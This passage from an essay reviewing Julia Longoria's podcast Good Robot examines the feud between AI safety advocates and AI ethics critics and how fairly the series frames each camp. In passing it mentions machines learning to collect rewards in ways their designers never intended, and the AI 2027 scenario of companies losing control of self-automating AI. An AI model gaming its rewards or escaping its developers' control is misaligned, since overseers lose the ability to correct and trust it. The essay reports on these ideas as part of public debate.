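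Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, made a broader accusation in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and a hope of transforming humanity through technology, and that they inherited this hope from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. They cite the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. They say people who want to build superintelligence and people who fear it belong to one tradition, because both think it could bring either utopia or extinction.

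*AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, includes a discussion of humans merging with machines, which some people see as doomsday and others as utopia. The speaker worries that in an exploitative economy, the merger would end up serving that economy's purposes, whatever people thought of the idea in principle.

Safety advocates reply that none of this bears on whether they are right, since an idea with unpleasant origins can still be true. The acronym also groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky, for example, wants a worldwide ban on the research that Altman's company does. Many of those who fear that AI could cause extinction don't come from any of the seven movements. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to develop modern AI, came to that view late in their careers.

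This reply is logically sound, but the critics have a reasonable answer. Longoria heard little at LessOnline beyond personal estimates and thought experiments. If the evidence is largely people's judgement, it is fair to ask who those people are and what they tend to overlook. Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on history. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a stated purpose, they argue, but a machine that is supposed to do everything has no such purpose, so nobody can test it properly. They want companies to build systems for specific tasks instead. Yudkowsky also thinks nobody knows how to make a general intelligence safe, so the two sides partly agree on this point.

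The two camps came close to an alliance in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter's first footnote cited the stochastic parrots paper. The four researchers who wrote that paper replied that they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media, but that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They objected that the letter was about imagined "digital minds" and left out the companies already exploiting workers and taking data.

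The contempt is mutual. When Hinton left Google that spring to warn about AI, CNN asked him about Gebru, and he said her concerns weren't as existentially serious as machines taking over. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organize protests at Google before leaving, replied that he hadn't shown up when Gebru and Mitchell were taking real risks. Hearing that the problem isn't existential is no comfort to someone the police have wrongly arrested. In *Unmasking AI* (2023), Buolamwini calls people harmed by such systems the "excoded".

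Mockery hurts the critics too. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* complains that the political left has persuaded itself to hate, mock and ignore AI all at once, although it would normally care about a technology that threatens so many livelihoods. People who think AI is mostly hype have good reason to resist it, but little reason to prepare for it. Our Opinions Are Correct's *Why Silicon Valley is Doomed to Misunderstand the Future* (2023), an interview with Buolamwini, shows some of this attitude. The hosts begin by recalling how quickly the noise about the metaverse died away. AI didn't fade in the same way, though the comparison was tempting a year after ChatGPT.

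### Who, me?

The fourth episode turns to the listener, drawing on the myth of Narcissus, who fell in love with his reflection in a pool because he didn't realize it was his own. A language model is a similar reflection, because it learned from people's writing and returns it in a form they can easily mistake for another person. The philosopher Shannon Vallor develops the comparison at length in *The AI Mirror* (2024). She argues that such systems reflect people's past, including their prejudices, and that the danger is in letting a picture of the past determine the future.

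The two guests listed for the episode, Kokotajlo and Piper, both did something about AI without running a company. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. The company's exit papers required him to promise never to criticize it, or else lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. He refused. Piper reported on the agreements for Vox in May 2024, and OpenAI dropped the condition and let him keep the shares.

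Revanur was 15 when she founded Encode Justice in 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure. The measure, which voters rejected, would have replaced cash bail with software that estimated the risk of releasing a defendant. That campaign addressed the kind of present harm the ethics critics care about. Four years later her organization was a sponsor of SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harm, which California's governor vetoed. Her career is probably the best argument in the series that people don't have to choose between the two camps.

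Longoria's sympathies are clear by the end of the first episode. She tells listeners of The TED AI Show that she can see why building something big that nobody understands is frightening, but that a hypothetical apocalypse doesn't keep her awake. She has "now questions", such as what OpenAI is doing with her voice. These are the ethics critics' questions, but she never adopts their view that the fear of extinction is nonsense. She includes a former OpenAI employee who has that fear in the finale.

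After the series, she discussed on the podcast TED Tech, among other things, how algorithms could help people consume ethically and find better information. Ethical consumption works best for products that people choose, such as a chatbot. The defendants in Revanur's first campaign wouldn't have chosen the software that assessed them, and Williams didn't choose to have his face searched, so they needed a vote or a law instead.

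## Is the framing fair, and how did each camp receive it?

Longoria is fairer to the people in the quarrel than to their arguments. In the first episode, members of both camps state their conclusions, but listeners hear few of their reasons.

### Who gets to speak

In the 46-minute version on The TED AI Show, Yudkowsky says only about 150 words to Longoria. More than two dozen are about who he is and what he is wearing (a sparkly shirt and a golden hat), and fewer than 50 are about the danger of superintelligence. He tells her everyone will die if anyone builds it, but doesn't explain why. Longoria also plays older recordings of him, several of them personal, including one in which he reads out a question about his IQ and another in which he says he often feels isolated.

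Piper supplies most of the reasoning. She explains it clearly, and Longoria, as her colleague, could question her at length. But Piper is summarizing someone else's case, and Longoria raises no objection for Yudkowsky to answer in the exchange she airs with him.

The critics fare worse in this episode. They speak in a few clips at the beginning and end, without being named, and they dismiss the fear of extinction without saying what is wrong with the argument for it. They have the next episode to themselves, but anyone who found the series through TED's rebroadcast of the first episode had to look for the second separately.

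Because the safety camp comes first, the critics enter the story as people who disagree with Yudkowsky. Longoria introduces them as technologists who didn't seize on any of his claims. But research on biased software has its own history, separate from worries about superintelligence, and Buolamwini's part in it began when face-detection software failed to detect her until she put on a white mask. The critics do get the last word in the first episode, with no reply from a rationalist. In its notes to the second episode, Vox presents "the ways AI is already harming us today" as fact. That is reasonable because those harms are documented, but Vox is also telling listeners which camp to believe before they have heard the evidence.

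Longoria's outsider stance also has mixed effects. It makes her generous to the rationalists. When they can't describe a catastrophe without a thought experiment, she allows that this might be the only way to describe a threat from such a young technology. But it also leads her to notice what is odd about them. She compares LessOnline to a costume party and twice remarks that the crowd is mostly "dudes". The series doesn't describe the critics' clothes or home lives, so they sound like the sensible people in the story.

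Longoria does include one good piece of evidence for the safety camp that isn't a thought experiment. Given a prompt for a witty perfume advertisement for the London Underground, GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, produces a statement that the Underground is a great place to advertise. ChatGPT produces an idea for a picture of the bottle among city lights and a passable slogan. Longoria later finds it hard to imagine a catastrophe from this kind of technology, and mentions that Google's AI once recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza. The glue is a fair joke about one product at one moment, but the two advertisements are much better evidence of where the technology was going.

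### Polyamory, the "sex cult" charge and the Bostrom email

Longoria reports that many of the rationalists she spoke to live in polyamorous communities because they think monogamy is irrational. She also airs an attendee talking about being involved in the kink community. Later she says that rationalists resent journalists who focus on polyamory, that some critics, "to put it crudely", call them a sex cult, and that Bostrom once made a racist claim about intelligence. All of this comes before her interview with Yudkowsky, and the mentions of the "sex cult" criticism and Bostrom's claim come immediately before it.

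Such details are arguably relevant because the first episode's main claim is that a small community shaped some very powerful companies, which makes how its members live and whom they trust part of the story. People who share houses, employers and donors may find it hard to criticize one another. In 2023, *Time* reported allegations of sexual harassment and abuse from several women in effective altruism, some of whom said that the overlap between work and polyamorous relationships had made it harder to refuse advances or complain. These allegations are a serious reason to discuss polyamory and would have told listeners far more than the insult Longoria repeats, but she leaves them out.

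Her sample was also unusual, because people who travel to a rationalist festival in the Bay Area are probably more immersed in the subculture than people who read the blog at home. In LessWrong's 2014 survey, about half of respondents preferred monogamy and roughly 15% preferred polyamory.

Bostrom made the remark in a 1996 email, when he was 23, to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group enthusiastic about technologies such as life extension. He wrote that Black people were "more stupid than whites", said he thought this was true, and used a racial slur to explain how people would take such a statement. In January 2023, after hearing that somebody was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material, he published the email himself with an apology, calling it disgusting and repudiating it. But he wouldn't say whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups because,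 he said, this wasn't his field, and many readers thought the apology evasive. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words. Oxford, his university, investigated and, according to Bostrom, concluded that he wasn't a racist and that the apology was sincere.

Longoria covers Bostrom's email in a few seconds and gives no date, which is unfair to the rationalists because he wrote it 13 years before LessWrong existed. She is kinder to Bostrom, since she doesn't mention that he left the central question open. She also omits that Yudkowsky, too, was active among the Extropians in the 1990s. That connection is one reason Gebru and Torres treat the email as part of the movement's history, while many rationalists see it as one man's disgrace.

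None of this answers the argument about AI. If training can't reliably give a machine the goals its developers want, the behavior of the people who discovered the problem doesn't change that. Longoria doesn't claim otherwise, and she attributes these attacks to the community's critics. But the order matters, because listeners hear reasons to distrust Yudkowsky shortly before he makes his case in under 50 words. Chivers's book, which Longoria's team credits as an inspiration, handles the same material more carefully. It considers at length whether the rationalists are a cult, and one chapter is called "You can't psychoanalyse your way to the truth".

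### Is it a religion?

Longoria says superintelligence has "some religious vibes". Her evidence comes mainly from the people building it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of "machines of loving grace", a phrase from a poem by Richard Brautigan. Asked on Joe Rogan's podcast about building a god, Altman said that whatever his company creates will still obey the laws of physics. Longoria thinks Altman's phrase about a magic intelligence in the sky sounds like God.

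The religious comparison fits the companies' advertising. It fits Yudkowsky less well, because he wants nobody to build superintelligence under present conditions. He could still be called a prophet of doom, but a comparison that fits so many different beliefs can't show whether a warning is true.

Rationalists have their own explanation of why the ideas spread. In *conversation among cade metz michael vassar jessica taylor*, a LessWrong discussion of a New York Times article about "techno-religion", one writer points out that the inventor Ray Kurzweil's books fit the religious label much better than Yudkowsky's work but didn't catch on in the same way. The writer thinks rationalism spread because it sounded credible to people who already spoke the language of science and technology. If so, calling it a religion misses what attracted its followers. Piper's memory of a blog about psychology,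 biases and experiments supports this.

The religious comparison is more useful for successionists, who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and don't appear in the first episode. In The Gray Area's *The people who want AI to replace us*, the Vox writer Sigal Samuel traces their vision to old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence. Successionists share the safety camp's belief that AI could replace people, but they welcome that outcome.

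### Positions outside the two camps

The split between two camps explains a personal feud but not the political dispute over AI, which also involves accelerationists, who want to develop the technology as fast as possible and oppose both camps. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress. A month before *Good Robot* came out, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future. Longoria presents the builders mainly as people who misread Yudkowsky, but some of them had read both camps and rejected their views.

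The journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose divide the debate differently, with sceptics such as Bender and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus at one pole and accelerationists at the other, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR*. They think both positions reflect self-interest, and they want to serve the "hundreds of millions of normal people" in between, whom Longoria calls normies. Their division also leaves people out, because someone who fears extinction doesn't belong at either pole.

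The first episode also leaves out the technical safety researchers at the AI companies. Longoria stresses how opaque language models are, but some researchers were already finding ways to look inside them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic identified millions of patterns of activity in one of the company's models, many of which matched recognizable concepts. When they strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge when answering unrelated questions and claimed to be the bridge. The work was far from explaining the whole model, but a researcher on such a team could have told Longoria how much is known about these systems and why someone who fears them might work for a company that builds them.

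The most surprising omission is the work of people who study both kinds of harm, because Longoria quotes one of them. Christian's broom story comes from *The Alignment Problem* (2020), which covers *Gender Shades*, racial bias in criminal court software, and machines that learn to collect rewards in ways their designers never wanted. Christian treats them all as cases of a system doing something people didn't intend. Longoria introduces him as a non-rationalist writer and uses only the part about rewards, so her listeners don't learn that her favourite explanation of the danger comes from a book about what the camps have in common.

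In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a sudden AI takeover from an accumulation of smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, that could weaken societies until a shock causes them to collapse. On her account, present harms can be part of an existential risk, so the critic who worries about AI killing people slowly may be closer to the safety camp than either side wants to admit.

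### Do the makers' ties show?

Future Perfect's roots in effective altruism probably affected who explained the argument more than what Longoria concluded. The most important voice in the first episode was a rationalist colleague she visited, and a producer without that connection might have chosen a computer scientist. But a producer trying to protect the movement would hardly have mentioned the Bostrom email or ended the first episode with the critics. Vox had also given critics airtime before the series, when *The Gray Area with Sean Illing* interviewed Gebru about topics including discrimination and the power of AI companies.

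The disclosure is uneven, however. Longoria discloses Vox Media's agreement with OpenAI, but in the first episode she describes Future Perfect only as a section about neglected issues that might turn out to be a big deal, without mentioning its origins. That episode doesn't mention effective altruism, so listeners meet Future Perfect's writer and its subject without being told of the connection to the movement.

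The agreement with OpenAI seems to have had little effect on the series. Longoria repeats Yudkowsky's view that the company is heading for catastrophe and wonders aloud what it is doing with her voice. She is lenient only in explaining the founders' behaviour as a misunderstanding of Yudkowsky, which OpenAI might well prefer to an explanation based on ambition and money. But Piper, who has reported critically on the company, gives much the same explanation, so there is no need to suspect commercial pressure.

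### Almost no public response

Neither camp seems to have published a sustained response to *Good Robot*, whether Yudkowsky and Piper on the safety side or Mitchell, Buolamwini, Gebru and Bender on the ethics side. The series doesn't seem to have received a major award or a substantial press review either. Short comments on social media could easily have gone unnoticed, and the lack of a response doesn't mean that either camp approved of the series.

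Most of what did appear was promotion. On 28 March 2025, WNYC's *Julia Longoria Presents Good Robot* (2025) announced the new series to subscribers of her earlier show, The Experiment. Longoria was a guest on Vox's own Gray Area on 7 April. TED's rebroadcast on 11 April and interview on 18 April show that a network outside Vox thought the series worth its listeners' time. But the rebroadcast opens by inviting listeners to hear more on TED Tech, where the host planned to ask Longoria about "the ethicists and skeptics leading the AI future". According to the description on the podcast app Metacast, the 21-minute conversation also covered how her experience reporting on the Supreme Court helps her condense complex topics. None of these items assesses the series as a review would.

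Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist sympathetic to the rationalists, received Chivers's book more warmly. In *Book Review*, he called it "a triumph" and said he had learned a good deal about the community's origins in the 1990s. Like Longoria, Chivers was a journalist from outside the community, but he had a whole book to examine the arguments and spoke with many of the community's notable figures.

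Effective altruists had complained about Future Perfect long before the series, even though the section was sympathetic to their movement. An early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, "Vox's 'Future Perfect' column frequently has flawed journalism", criticized articles that its author thought were poorly argued or politically one-sided. These complaints were about written articles from years earlier, so they don't show what anyone thought of *Good Robot*.

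### The quarrel since the series

Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025, less than two weeks after the finale. It describes, in dated stages, how AI companies might automate their own research and lose control of the result. Longoria had asked for this kind of concrete scenario at LessOnline. Critics could now dispute specifics, such as how fast automated research would go, which is more productive than arguing about paperclips.

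That September, Samuel responded to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in an essay for Vox. She argued that the case of the "AI doomers" is less an argument than a worldview that lets believers fit new evidence into what they already think. Longoria's remark about religious vibes expresses the same suspicion more lightly. Samuel's criticism is better because she identifies a fault in the reasoning, and Yudkowsky could answer her, for instance by naming a result that would change his mind.

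*The Last Invention*, a podcast series that began in October 2025, also covers the shared origin of the people who fear AI and the people who want to speed it up. A guest on the show calls it "a very interesting piece of history" that very few people have told well. Longoria had told much of it in *Good Robot* seven months earlier, which suggests that her series made little impression on some of the people it was about.

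Other podcasters were drawn to stories about the machines themselves. In *A Brief History of Podcasts Talking about A.I*, Myers (2026) and a co-host look back at four years of these stories, including the Microsoft Bing chatbot's declarations of love to Roose and an endless conversation between two copies of Claude. Longoria also uses the Bing story, but only as a brief clip before turning to the people who disagree about what it means.

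The tone of the quarrel has not softened much. In September 2026, technology critic Ed Zitron's podcast *Better Offline* criticized what it called the "AI safety cult", and Gebru appeared on the podcast *Vibe Check* the same month. For its second episode, *Machine Gods* invited two safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI to give their side. Longoria had made a similar choice with Kokotajlo, and people who have worked at these companies can at least describe what they saw.
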